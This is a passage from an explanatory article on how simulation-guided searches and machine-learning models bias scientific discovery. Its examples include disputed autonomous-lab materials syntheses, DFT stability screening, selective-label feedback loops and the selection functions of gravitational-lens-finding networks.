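| The computed pattern fits the data too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
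| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is already in the ICSD | 3 |

Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none of these problems, and other chemists had recently reported it too.

The most common problem was missed disorder. People had made Mg₃NiO₄ by regrinding and reheating a failed A-Lab sample, but its diffraction pattern lacks the peak at 21.1° that ordered magnesium and nickel would cause. The remaining peaks match an ordinary solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the two metals mix at random. The size of the repeating unit also fits a solid solution with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. It is 4.203 ångströms in the sample, about a quarter of the way from pure magnesium oxide (4.214) to nickel oxide (4.172).

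For some other targets, X-rays could barely detect the order even if it existed. In one group of five lead antimony oxides, a second metal takes some of the antimony's positions. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. When the second metal is tin, which has only one electron fewer than antimony, the ordered and disordered crystals give almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's data for this target with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, a peak at 9.3° would have shown whether the crystal was ordered, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

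The missing peak rules out the predicted order in Mg₃NiO₄. The evidence is weaker for the tin compound, which might be ordered, but a known compound fits the data equally well, so the data give no reason to believe that it is. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not present their fits as definitive. They stress that other recipes might still produce the ordered crystals.

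### How a library of ordered structures hides the error

The error can pass through the whole process even if every step meets its own standard. The steps below use Mg₃NiO₄ as an example.

1. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide dissolve in each other in any proportion, and chemists have studied the resulting crystals for many years.
2. DFT can't represent the random mixture directly, so the database contains an ordered arrangement with the formula Mg₃NiO₄.
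3. No measured crystal has that arrangement, so the database labels it theoretical and the search treats it as new. A search by formula can miss the known material, which the ICSD lists in other proportions, such as MgNiO₂.
4. The laboratory heats the ingredients, and the metals mix at random.
5. The product's pattern has nearly all the peaks of the predicted crystal, because the atoms occupy the same framework. Only the peaks that depend on order are missing.
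6. The network has to choose from its library. If the library contains no disordered version, the ordered target may be the closest match.
7. Refinement minimises the total mismatch, and a small missing peak adds little to it.
8. The laboratory records a success, which appears to confirm that DFT predicted a stable new crystal.

The network's training may make step 6 worse. In the 2021 version, the simulated variations changed peak heights by up to 50%, to imitate powders whose grains are not randomly oriented. A network trained this way learns to give little weight to peak heights, even though those heights may be the only sign of order.

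Szymanski and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete library in 2021. They gave the network simulated patterns of 20 known solid solutions, crystals with variable proportions of their elements. With only fixed-composition crystals in the library, it identified the right structure for 11. After they added hypothetical solid solutions to the library, it identified 19. They also measured four real samples with disordered metals. The network recognised all four structures with the larger library and none with the smaller one.

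The A-Lab's library also contained measured structures from the ICSD, so for some targets the network could choose a known structure instead. The team also caught some of the disorder when a poor fit made them suspect it. They then fitted a disordered version of the target, as they did for Mg₃NiO₄, and counted the result as a success if the framework and overall composition were right. For such samples, the error was in the definition of success, not in the network.

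### The reply and the 2026 correction

The A-Lab's developers first replied that the materials were new to the A-Lab, meaning that its algorithms had not trained on them. In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They wrote that they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

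They also analysed the diffraction patterns again by hand, and the journal *Nature* had reviewers assess the result. They removed one compound from the original 41 because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-rays alone. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues tabulated, which included two compounds made with human help and left out seven partial successes.)

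Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a different material, often one chemists already knew. The looser definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound with a given composition and framework. Testing the prediction requires the stricter definition, because DFT had computed the energy of the ordered crystal. Order also affects properties people want from new materials, such as magnetism and catalytic activity.

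Leeman and colleagues explained several of the diffraction patterns as mixtures of known compounds, whereas the reanalysis found that all 36 confirmed patterns could be fitted satisfactorily only by including the target compound. Measuring the composition of individual grains would help distinguish these explanations where the proposed compounds contain different elements. It can't show whether two metals are ordered, but neutron diffraction sometimes can, because neighbouring elements in the periodic table that scatter X-rays similarly may scatter neutrons differently.

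### Diffraction software that reports rival explanations

The Berkeley group has since built Dara, a program that looks for alternative explanations (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). It tries combinations of up to five known compounds, refines the promising ones and reports every combination that fits well. For one sample containing six elements, it found four explanations with errors between 2.20% and 2.33%, too close to choose between. If a predicted crystal and a known one fit equally well, Dara alerts the user and suggests measuring the composition.

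In a test on the products of 20 reactions, a human expert accounted for every peak in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade, a widely used commercial program, in 7. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the close agreement with Dara is weaker evidence than it looks. The A-Lab now uses Dara, which had processed 2,453 patterns for the group and its collaborators by July 2025.

Dara still depends on its library, so it can't identify certain disordered battery materials made of lithium, manganese, titanium and oxygen, because the ICSD has no reference structure for them. *MatDiffract* (2026), another new program, searches a library of patterns simulated from DFT structures and could repeat the ordering error unless someone adds disordered versions to that library.

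### Thirty-four predictions tested with disordered alternatives

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds, half of them containing silicon, germanium or tin. They chose compounds on or near the hulls of three databases: the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and reheated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

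When they identified the products, they added a fully disordered version of every ordered structure to the library. The outcomes were:

| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Another ordered structure, with slightly more energy | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
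| An unidentified product that does not match the prediction | 4 |

The team later searched the literature more thoroughly and found that three of the eight compounds in the first two rows had been reported before. One of them had been in the ICSD all along, although the Materials Project labelled it theoretical. By the strictest standard, the experiment produced three new materials: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

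Three targets remained ambiguous after comparison with the disordered alternatives. In two of them, iron and cobalt could be either ordered or mixed. The two elements differ by one electron, so the peaks that would reveal order would be at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak. The team listed all three targets as disordered, so as many as nine targets, rather than six, may have formed the predicted structure.

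Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For two titanium–platinum compounds, the computed stability margins differ between databases by about 100 meV per atom.

Other tests have had very different success rates. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Narayan's group attempted 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. Prein's group made 7 of 16 database targets, but 6 of those 7 were already known. Gautier's group made 15 of 16, all with the predicted order and at previously unreported compositions.

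Gautier's group had searched one well-understood family of compounds and chosen targets far below the hull. The six products it obtained in pure form were stable by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin of the eight targets that formed in the 2026 test. Unlike a margin of 10 meV, one this large leaves room for errors in the calculation and for the effect of disorder.

Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between a material's computed stability and whether the A-Lab succeeded in making it. One possible reason is that they counted disordered products as successes. A disordered crystal may form easily regardless of how stable its ordered version is in DFT calculations.

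### Models that predict disorder

About half the entries in the ICSD have some form of disorder. Researchers can approximate a random mixture by computing many ordered arrangements in a larger cell, but this is too slow for millions of candidates. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a faster method, a neural network by Jakob and colleagues that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. The network was trained on measured compounds, so it can supply information that an ordered DFT calculation leaves out, but it can't predict which elements will mix.

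The network assigned 14 of the 34 targets a probability of disorder above 50%. None of these 14 formed as predicted, and nine formed a disordered version. But the team had selected eight of the low-probability targets partly because their probability was low, and several of them failed in other ways. LaNiSi₃, for example, broke up into known compounds although its predicted probability of disorder was low.

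### What machine-learned potentials add

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on DFT calculations to predict the energy of any arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. It is much faster than DFT, so researchers use it to screen many candidates and to simulate how the atoms move.

The training data need to include unfavourable arrangements of atoms. Pandey, Qu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals* that a related kind of model ranks competing structures well if it learns from both low-energy and higher-energy ones. Potentials trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions tend to underestimate how quickly the energy rises when the atoms move, so they predict crystals that are too soft and can predict their vibrations incorrectly.

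A small average error also doesn't guarantee a good selection. Suppose a potential with typical errors of 30 meV per atom screens 1,000 crystals lying 30 meV per atom below the hull and 10,000 lying 30 meV per atom above it. If the errors are normally distributed, it will classify about 840 of the stable crystals and about 1,590 of the unstable ones as stable. Only about 35% of the crystals it selects are then stable, although it classifies 84% of all the crystals correctly. As in docking, the candidates with the best predicted energies are also more likely to have errors that make them look too stable. Useful benchmarks therefore report how many of the selected crystals are stable, as well as the average error.

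Benchmarks of stability usually treat DFT results as correct. A potential with a perfect score would reproduce DFT's errors and still leave out disorder, temperature and the synthesis route. Better potentials let researchers search more crystals, but only experiments can show how often the DFT predictions are wrong.

Di Gianluca and colleagues used the MatterSim potential to check whether the predicted crystals would be stable when their atoms vibrate. If a small displacement lowers the energy, the atoms will move away from the predicted structure. For eight targets, every structure that any database placed below the hull failed this check, and none of the eight formed. The predicted structure of YCoSi₃ also failed, which explains why the compound formed a different structure, 8 meV per atom higher in energy. The related compound YCoSi also formed a structure other than the predicted one,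 but the check could not explain this because both structures passed.

Eleven targets met all three criteria, with a disorder probability below 20%, a position below the hull in OQMD and a pass on the vibration check. Eight of them formed, and none of the other 23 targets did.

This rule is promising, but the team assembled it after seeing which targets had formed, so the same 34 results can't test it fairly. One of the three new compounds, ZrPt₅Si, has a disorder probability that rounds to 20%, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have excluded it. Results from Gautier's group offer some outside support, since 10 of its 15 products have a disorder probability below 20% and their margins were large. A prospective test would apply the rule to new targets, including some that it excludes.

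## How a search comes to confirm its own choices

Researchers who test only the candidates they rate highly learn which of those fail, but not which of the others would have succeeded. When the results also guide the next choice, this imbalance carries over from round to round. Suppose chemists tried to make only crystals that pass all three criteria of the rule that fitted the 34 crystal predictions. The failures would help them improve the rule for crystals that pass, but the excluded crystals would keep their low rating even if many of them could be made. Such target selection is self-confirming because nobody tests the candidates that could show its low ratings are wrong.

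### Two regions, one of them never tested

Suppose a team is searching two regions, A and B, which could be two families of crystals or two kinds of star. A simulator predicts that 30% of the candidates in A and 5% of those in B are what the team is looking for. The true shares are 15% in A and 30% in B. The team can test 100 candidates a round and always picks them from the region with the higher estimate, a policy known as greedy search.

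The team also has to decide how far to trust the simulator. Suppose it gives each prediction the weight of 100 earlier tests, as if it had already made 30 finds in 100 tests of A and 5 in 100 tests of B. The first round yields about 15 finds, all from A, and the estimate for A falls to 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. Later rounds bring that estimate closer to the true rate of 15%, but it stays well above the 5% estimate for B. The team therefore never tests B and keeps making 15 finds a round when it could make 30.

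A reviewer would see nothing wrong in the discovery record. The estimate for A improves every round, and the latest forecasts agree well with the latest results.

A greedy team would discover its mistake about B only if A turned out worse than B's low rating of 5%. If 3% of A were finds, the team's estimate for A would drop below 5% after about 13 rounds, and the team would move to B. A fairly good region therefore keeps a team from looking elsewhere for longer than a bad one does.

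The alternative is exploration, which means spending part of the budget on candidates that the model ranks low or is unsure about. Suppose the team gives B 10 of its 100 tests each round. After n tests of B, its estimate is on average:

(5 + 0.3n) ÷ (100 + n)

This passes 15%, the true rate in A, after 67 tests, which the team reaches in the seventh round. The estimate for A is still slightly too high then, so B takes the lead only after the ninth round.

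| After round | Greedy: estimate for A | Greedy: estimate for B | 10% exploration: estimate for A | 10% exploration: estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 5.0% | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 5.0% | 19.1% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 16.9% | 5.0% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| 9 | 16.5% | 5.0% | 16.6% | 16.8% |

Exploration leads to more finds here even before the switch, about 149 in nine rounds compared with 135 without it. The team could not have known this in advance. By the simulator's figures, moving ten tests from A to B would mean 2.5 fewer finds a round, which is why it is hard to decide how many tests to set aside for exploration.

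The number of tests needed grows with the weight given to the simulator's prediction. In this example, it is two-thirds of the number of observations the prediction counts as, so a prediction that counts as 10 observations takes 7 tests to overturn, and one that counts as 1,000 takes 667. Teams seldom set this weight on purpose. If they add a few dozen test results to a training set of many thousand simulated examples and weight them all equally, the simulated examples can easily outweigh the test results.

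The delay also depends on how long each round takes. A batch of made-to-order molecules takes four to five weeks, so seven rounds take about seven or eight months. For planets with orbits of a year or more, seven rounds would take at least seven years. Sparse or noisy results, which Zitnik describes as a problem in biomedical research, slow the correction further.

Correcting the simulator can even make the error about B worse. When A yields half the predicted finds, the team may conclude that the simulator overestimates finds by a factor of two and halve all its predictions. B's rating then falls to 2.5%, when it should have risen to 30%.

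### How other fields describe the problem

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that look worse at first than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options. Researchers who study organisations call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and from then on avoided cold ones too. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but the learner also stays longer with poor options.

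The effect can occur even when a learner only tests an option less often after poor results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner who tries an option with a true average of zero. After two tries, the learner tries it ten more times if the average result was positive, but only once more if it was negative. The learner's final average is, on average, 0.14 standard deviations too low, and 59% of such learners end up below zero. This happens because a bad start makes up two of three results, while a good start makes up only two of twelve. Learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly are right on average, but more than half of them still end up too pessimistic. The bias shrinks as tests accumulate, so it matters most when there are few tests.

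In law, the corresponding problem is selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. A program trained on court records therefore learns how often released defendants with certain characteristics miss hearings, which may differ from the rate for all defendants with those characteristics if they were released. The records also make it hard to test a replacement for the judges because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

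Statisticians can correct for selective labels if two conditions hold. First, every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled, a condition called overlap. Second, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of which to label must not depend on the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions, with the chance of a label always above a fixed positive minimum, to determine exactly how well an algorithm could perform. If a decision-maker has seen information missing from the records, the paper derives only a range of possible values, and only for certain measures of error.

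In bail cases, the condition about recorded characteristics is the doubtful one, because judges see things that the files leave out. When a model steers a search, the selection rule is known exactly unless people also review the list, but a strict cut-off leaves candidates below it no chance of being tested. If A and B each hold 1,000 candidates and the team tests only A, it will know of 150 finds, but the total could be anywhere from 150 to 1,150.

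In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest dealing with missing overlap by accepting the experts' verdict wherever the experts are consistent. They worked with calls to a child-protection hotline, where the outcome is known only if staff investigate. They recorded a call as harmless if the chance of an investigation was below 5%. This is sensible if the staff are good at spotting harmless calls. In a search guided by a simulator, the equivalent would be to record every low-ranked candidate as a failure, which would add the simulator's mistake about B to the training data as a fact.

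Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what happens when a model learns from counts of past finds. In their model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one area and black for the other. A police officer draws a ball each day, patrols the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random value, rather than at half, and the distribution of that value depends only on the balls present at the start. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the 11% area ends up with all the patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it. The remedy is to discount finds by effort, so if the police spend 90% of their days in an area, they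 discard 90% of the crimes they discover there.

The urn model is less harmful to a scientific search than the greedy policy. The officer chooses by chance and so keeps visiting both areas, and the richer area does receive most of the patrols in the long run. But the record then shows nearly all the finds in that area, although the other is almost as rich. Reaching that point can also take a very long time. If both areas start with the same count, the model's average growth rates imply that the 11% area would receive nine patrols in ten only after the other area's count had grown about 3.5-billion-fold. Until then, the starting records and early luck largely determine where the officer goes.

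Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, describe the same feedback more generally and call it feedback covariate shift. Researchers draw training examples from one distribution of candidates. The model they train then determines the distribution of the next candidates, while the relation between a candidate and its true result stays the same. The model's average error on the training distribution is therefore a poor guide to its error on the new candidates, partly because of the optimizer's curse. Fannjiang and colleagues adapt conformal prediction, the method that controlled the error rate in the docking study, by weighting each example by how much more likely the new selection procedure is to pick it than the original sampling was. For each chosen candidate, the adapted method gives a range that contains the true result at least as often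 as the user specifies. The ranges tend to be wider for candidates unlike the training examples.

A test of the method used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein. Other researchers had already measured the brightness of every variant, so the result was known for any variant the model chose. Most searches lack such a complete set of measurements. The method's guarantee also depends on two conditions. First, the selection procedure must never choose a candidate that the original sampling could not have produced, which is another form of the overlap condition. Second, the relation between candidates and results must be the same in training and testing. This second condition fails when the training results come from a simulator and the test results from a laboratory, so the method can't make up for a faulty simulator.

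### Random reactions compared with chosen ones

Chemists have tested whether a less selective record makes better training data. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied metal oxides that crystallise around small organic molecules called amines. The published structures of these oxides contain 415 different amines, but just 70 of them appear in 79% of the structures.

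An experiment found no sign that popular amines work better than others. The team ran 548 reactions, about ten with each of 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare or absent in the published structures. A program drew the acidity and the amount of amine at random within physical limits, with values near the published recipe most likely. The students who ran the reactions and scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular. Of the popular amines, 17 (63%) gave a good crystal at least once, compared with 21 (75%) of the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

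The team then compared the random reactions, as training data, with reactions from the laboratory's own notebooks. Three students had run the notebook reactions over three years, almost always at a pH of 8, the value in the first published recipe. The notebooks included failures, so the two sets differed mainly in the conditions tried. The team kept only the 37 amines that occurred in both sets, trained several kinds of model on each set and chose the best model from each. It then tested these two models on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that neither model had seen.

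| | Trained on human-chosen reactions | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 46% | 85% |
| Amines with a correctly predicted success, out of 7 | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. The two-region example would lead us to expect this pessimism about untried conditions.

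The team ran a further 100 reactions, each of which only one model had predicted would succeed. For six amines, all of these predictions came from the model trained on random reactions, and each amine gave at least one success. For two others, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 reactions compared with 12 in 20.

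The main comparison favours random data in one respect, because the test reactions came from the same random procedure as one of the training sets. That test suits a chemist who wants to try new conditions, but training on the notebooks might work better for someone who plans to stay near pH 8. The result also comes from one laboratory and one family of reactions. Fujinuma, DeCost and colleagues (2021), in *Reflections on the future of machine learning for materials research*, add that people still limited the options the program drew from, for instance by including only amines. Schrier and Norquist, who led the work, write in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is better than relying on people's habits but is not the best way to build a training set.

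### Loops that close on simulation alone

Laboratory tests are slow, so some groups test their model's choices with a more computationally demanding simulation and train on its output instead. In the two-region example, a team that tested candidates with the same simulator that produced its original training data would see A score 30% in every round. Even the overestimate would go uncorrected, and the team would become more confident in it.

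Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InvDesMobility*, ran such a loop to look for semiconductors a few atoms thick with high carrier mobility, meaning that electric charges move through them easily. They took 516 candidates from a database and used DFT to compute four mobilities for each, covering negative and positive charges in two directions. Of these 2,064 values, they kept 573, from 280 materials, that passed a set of reliability checks. They used the structures of those materials to train a program that generates new crystals, and the 573 mobilities to train a model that ranks those crystals.

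Over several rounds, the generator produced 2.4 million structures. The team sent 102 of them to the full DFT calculation and kept 86 new mobility values from 41 chemical formulas. The counts for one batch of 100,000 structures show where the others dropped out:

| Filter | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Not a duplicate or close to a known structure | 11,298 |
| Unit cell with right angles throughout | 1,572 |
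| Semiconductor | 363 |
| Acceptable formation energy | 354 |
| Stable when the atoms vibrate | 15 |
| Right angles still present afterwards | 13 |
| Top of the mobility ranking | 10 |

The ranking model removed only three structures from this batch. Fixed filters made all the other exclusions, and one of them, which required right angles, excluded 86% of the distinct structures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rule leaves out potentially interesting semiconductors, and no result from the loop could show how many.

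The ranking model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about five, but they were still useful for setting priorities. In cross-validation on the 280 materials, the model's top 28 included 8 of the true top 28, while a random selection would include about three. Li and colleagues therefore use the model only to decide which calculations to run next, and never treat its predictions as results.

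Mobility depends on a chain of intermediate quantities, and the program can return a normal-looking number even when one of the fits along the way is poor. Li and colleagues' reliability checks are meant to keep such numbers out of the training data, where they would misdirect the next round of the search. The checks can't detect errors in the theory, however. The calculations leave out magnetism, crystal defects and some of the ways vibrating atoms slow the charges. These omissions affect the training values and the later validation in the same way, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for rare-earth compounds, where the missing effects may matter most, and they present their mobilities as results under one protocol, not as final properties.

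The checks can also leave gaps in the ranking model's training data. The data excludes materials with no reliable value, so the model learns little about any family on which the calculation often fails, even if that family is a good one. The team keeps the rejected results in its public records, where others can look for families with many failures.

Neither GNoME's loop nor the docking shortcuts can detect errors in the simulator. Both can still correct a trained model that imitates the simulator badly, and exploration takes only computing time. To check the model, a team could run the full calculation on a few hundred randomly chosen candidates that the model rejected and count how many score well.

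### When a loop corrects itself

Researchers are less likely to overlook an underrated region if they account for uncertainty when choosing where to test. One common rule ranks each region by its estimate plus an allowance for the estimate's uncertainty. A region with few tests gets a large allowance, so it gets some tests, which either confirm the low rating or raise it.

The rule works only if the stated uncertainty is realistic. If the prediction for B is given the weight of 100 observations, 5% plus two standard deviations is about 9%. That is still below the 15% at which A settles, so the team never tries B. If the prediction is given the weight of only 10 observations, the upper limit is about 18%, and the team eventually tries B. A model trained on one simulator will often understate its uncertainty. Researchers commonly estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring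 how much they disagree, but models trained on the same simulator may well agree even where the simulator is wrong.

The loop also needs a record of its failures. If the team in the example enters only its successes, the first round adds 15 finds and no failures to the starting 30 out of 100. The estimate for A then rises to 39% instead of falling to 22.5%, so even an overestimate goes uncorrected. Published records often leave out failures. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a standard reference work in which 71% of the listed alloys form a metallic glass (a metal without a crystal structure), while the estimated share among all alloys is 5%.

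Some overlap between the favoured and neglected regions is also necessary. Part of it can come from similarity between candidates. If some candidates in A share the feature that makes B rich, they will succeed more often than predicted, and a model that uses this feature can raise its rating of B without any tests there. Overlap can also come from people who choose differently. The bail study by Lakkaraju and colleagues compares a program with human judges by using differences in the judges' leniency. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, so the outcomes of those releases are known. Two laboratories with different habits can fill gaps in each other's records in the same way, as long as they share their failures.

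Researchers can also create overlap on purpose. In *ET-AL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 computed materials and made the set lopsided, for example by removing all the less stable crystals of two symmetry types. They then added just under 1,000 more materials, chosen either at random or by a program that found the symmetry types whose energies varied least and picked materials to increase that variation. Models trained with the program's choices predicted the stiffness of 5,000 other materials more accurately than models trained with the random ones. The experiment shows that a program can find and fill such gaps, but not how much real databases would gain, because all the data were computed and the team had created the gaps itself.

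Chemists also created overlap when they tested molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores. Their results suggest that the low scores are right on average, though the low-scoring molecules could still include a family with many active members. Nobody has made a comparable check of the systems that the Earth-like planet predictor rejected.

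## How the record of discoveries misgrades the model that guided it

Candidates that nobody examines also distort how scientists grade a model. Precision depends only on the candidates the model chose, but recall also depends on how many finds exist in total, a number scientists usually take from the discovery record. If the model helped fill that record, the record lacks most of the finds the model missed, so the model's recall looks too high.

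### A better model with a worse grade

Suppose a patch of sky contains 1,000 gravitational lenses, half of them large and half small. Model A finds 60% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones, or 400 in all. Astronomers confirm all 400, and these become the record. Another team then builds model B, which finds half of each kind, or 500 lenses. Neither model produces false positives, and among lenses of the same size, B is equally likely to find those that A found and those that A missed.

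| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses found | 400 | 500 |
| True recall | 40% | 50% |
| Found lenses that are on the record | 400 | 200 |
| Recall measured on the record | 100% | 50% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| Precision if unlisted objects count as non-lenses | 100% | 40% |

Model B finds more lenses, but its measured recall is half that of model A. Its precision also looks poor if the examiners treat every unlisted object as a non-lens, because 300 of the lenses it found are not in the record.

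The examiners can correct the precision by inspecting B's selections. Adding the 300 new lenses brings the record to 700, which puts A's recall at 57% and B's at 71%. This ranks the models correctly, but both recall figures are still too high because the record lacks 300 lenses that neither model found.

### Detectability and findability

How far a record misleads depends on which objects the search tends to miss. Its selection function describes this by giving the probability that the search picks up an object with given properties. Herle, O'Riordan and Vegetti (2023), in *Selection functions of strong lens finding neural networks*, split this probability into two factors:

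selection probability = detectability × findability

Detectability is the probability that the distorted images of the background galaxy appear as clearly distinct features in the telescope's picture. Findability is the probability that the search then identifies the picture as a lens. A ring too small for the telescope to resolve has low detectability, which a better network can't raise. Findability depends on the network and on how strict a cut-off the astronomers use.

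The team measured findability for three networks of a common type, each trained on its own set of a million simulated images, half of them lenses. The first set had smooth, simple lens galaxies. The second used realistic galaxies with features such as spiral arms, which are easy to mistake for arcs. The third contained lensed quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, which look like points of light. The team tested each network on 200,000 more images of the kind it had trained on, so there was no sim-to-real gap. Each network classified more than 99.6% of them correctly.

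Herle and colleagues then made the cut-off stricter, as a large survey must when people can inspect only a small share of the images, and compared the lenses that still passed with all the lenses in the test. The table gives medians for the network trained on realistic galaxies, with cut-offs expressed as the network's confidence in standard deviations (σ).

| | All lenses | Cut-off at 8σ | Cut-off at 12σ |
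|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ring (arcseconds) | 0.839 | 0.879 | 1.04 |
| Radius of the background galaxy (arcseconds) | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.194 |
| Concentration of its light (Sérsic index) | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.62 |

The size of the ring, known as the Einstein radius, influenced all three networks more than any other property. Arcs farther from the lens galaxy are easier to separate from its light. The network trained on realistic galaxies also favoured larger and more concentrated background galaxies, which produce clearer arcs.

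At the strictest cut-off in the table, the median ring is 24% larger than in the full set. The simulated lenses are all at one distance and the background galaxies all at another, so the mass inside a ring is proportional to the square of its radius. The median mass of the selected lenses is therefore about 54% higher than in the full set, even though the network is almost perfectly accurate on the full test. Herle and colleagues warn that the cut-off at which such biases become important depends on the simulations. They tested convolutional networks, and expect the kinds of bias and their relative strengths to be similar in other networks of this type.

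### Five networks on the same patch of sky

The search of Euclid's first major data release gave astronomers a chance to compare the preferences of networks on real lenses. Vincken and colleagues ran all five of its networks on a calibration field of 50 square degrees containing about 1.4 million objects. Volunteers and then experts inspected a selection of these and graded 627 as definite or probable lenses. (Some systems appear more than once because several of the images show the same arcs. Without duplicates there are 500.)

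The networks ranked these lenses differently. The correlation between two networks' rankings ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, where 1 means an identical order.

The team then looked for the causes among 7,963 lenses from the full release with a reliable model of their mass and light. AstroVink and the pair of networks by Fogliardi and colleagues ranked large lenses highest. The other three networks ranked lenses lower once the Einstein radius exceeded about 1.5 to 2 arcseconds. Zoobot gave higher rankings to faint systems, and the Fogliardi pair gave higher rankings to bright ones.

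These results only partly support the expectation that networks generally rank large lenses higher. They also come only from lenses that the search found. If all five networks rank very small lenses low, few of those lenses reach the catalogue, and comparing lenses within the catalogue can't reveal the bias.

All five networks gave lower rankings to lens galaxies whose light is spread out, as it is in disc galaxies. Vincken and colleagues suggest that the training data may be responsible, since many of the simulated lenses used luminous red galaxies. Adding more networks with the same bias would recover few of the missing disc galaxies.

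Where the networks differ, combining them helps. The table shows how many of the 627 graded lenses appeared near the top of the rankings.

| Objects taken from each network | Best single network | All five together |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 337 | 492 |
| Top 2,000 | 422 | 569 |
| Top 10,000 | 534 | 623 |

The way the 627 lenses were found almost guaranteed a result close to 100% in the last row, so that row is weak evidence that the five networks miss fewer than 1% of lenses. About half of the roughly 60,000 objects shown to volunteers came from the upper parts of the networks' rankings, and the rest were chosen at random. The random half covered only 2% of the field. At one lens per 2,200 objects, it would have contained about 14 lenses, and the networks probably ranked most of those highly too.

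Suppose the field contained another 100 lenses that all five networks ranked too low to be included. The random sample would have picked up about two of them, and the other 98 would be missing from both the 623 and the 627, so the result would still look nearly perfect. The comparison does show how much the networks add to one another, which was its purpose. Vincken and colleagues acknowledge that lenses unlike the training examples may never reach inspection.

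The rank correlations between the networks are low, but they have a similar weakness, because the team calculated them only for the 627 graded lenses. That group leaves out most of the lenses that all five networks rank low. Including them would raise the correlations, so the reported values probably understate how much the networks agree.

### Estimating the missing lenses from the overlap

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If they marked 100 fish and 20 of the 80 in the second catch have marks, they estimate that a quarter of all the fish are marked, which gives a total of 100 × 80 ÷ 20, or 400. The general formula, known as capture–recapture, is:

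estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) ÷ number in both

Two networks can serve as the two catches. AstroVink found 399 of the graded lenses, the Fogliardi pair found 422, and 317 were found by both. The estimated total is 399 × 422 ÷ 317, or about 531, which is impossible because the experts had already graded 627 lenses.

The table repeats the calculation for the three pairs whose overlaps Vincken and colleagues discuss. Their chart labels these counts as coming from the top 10,000 objects, but the counts match the paper's results for the top 2,000. The fourth column shows the overlap expected if the two networks found lenses independently and the total were 627.

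| Networks | Found by each | Found by both | Expected overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroVink and the Fogliardi pair | 399 and 422 | 317 | 269 | 531 |
| A four-layer network and Zoobot | 153 and 272 | 98 | 66 | 425 |
| An average of eight networks and the four-layer network | 217 and 153 | 110 | 53 | 302 |

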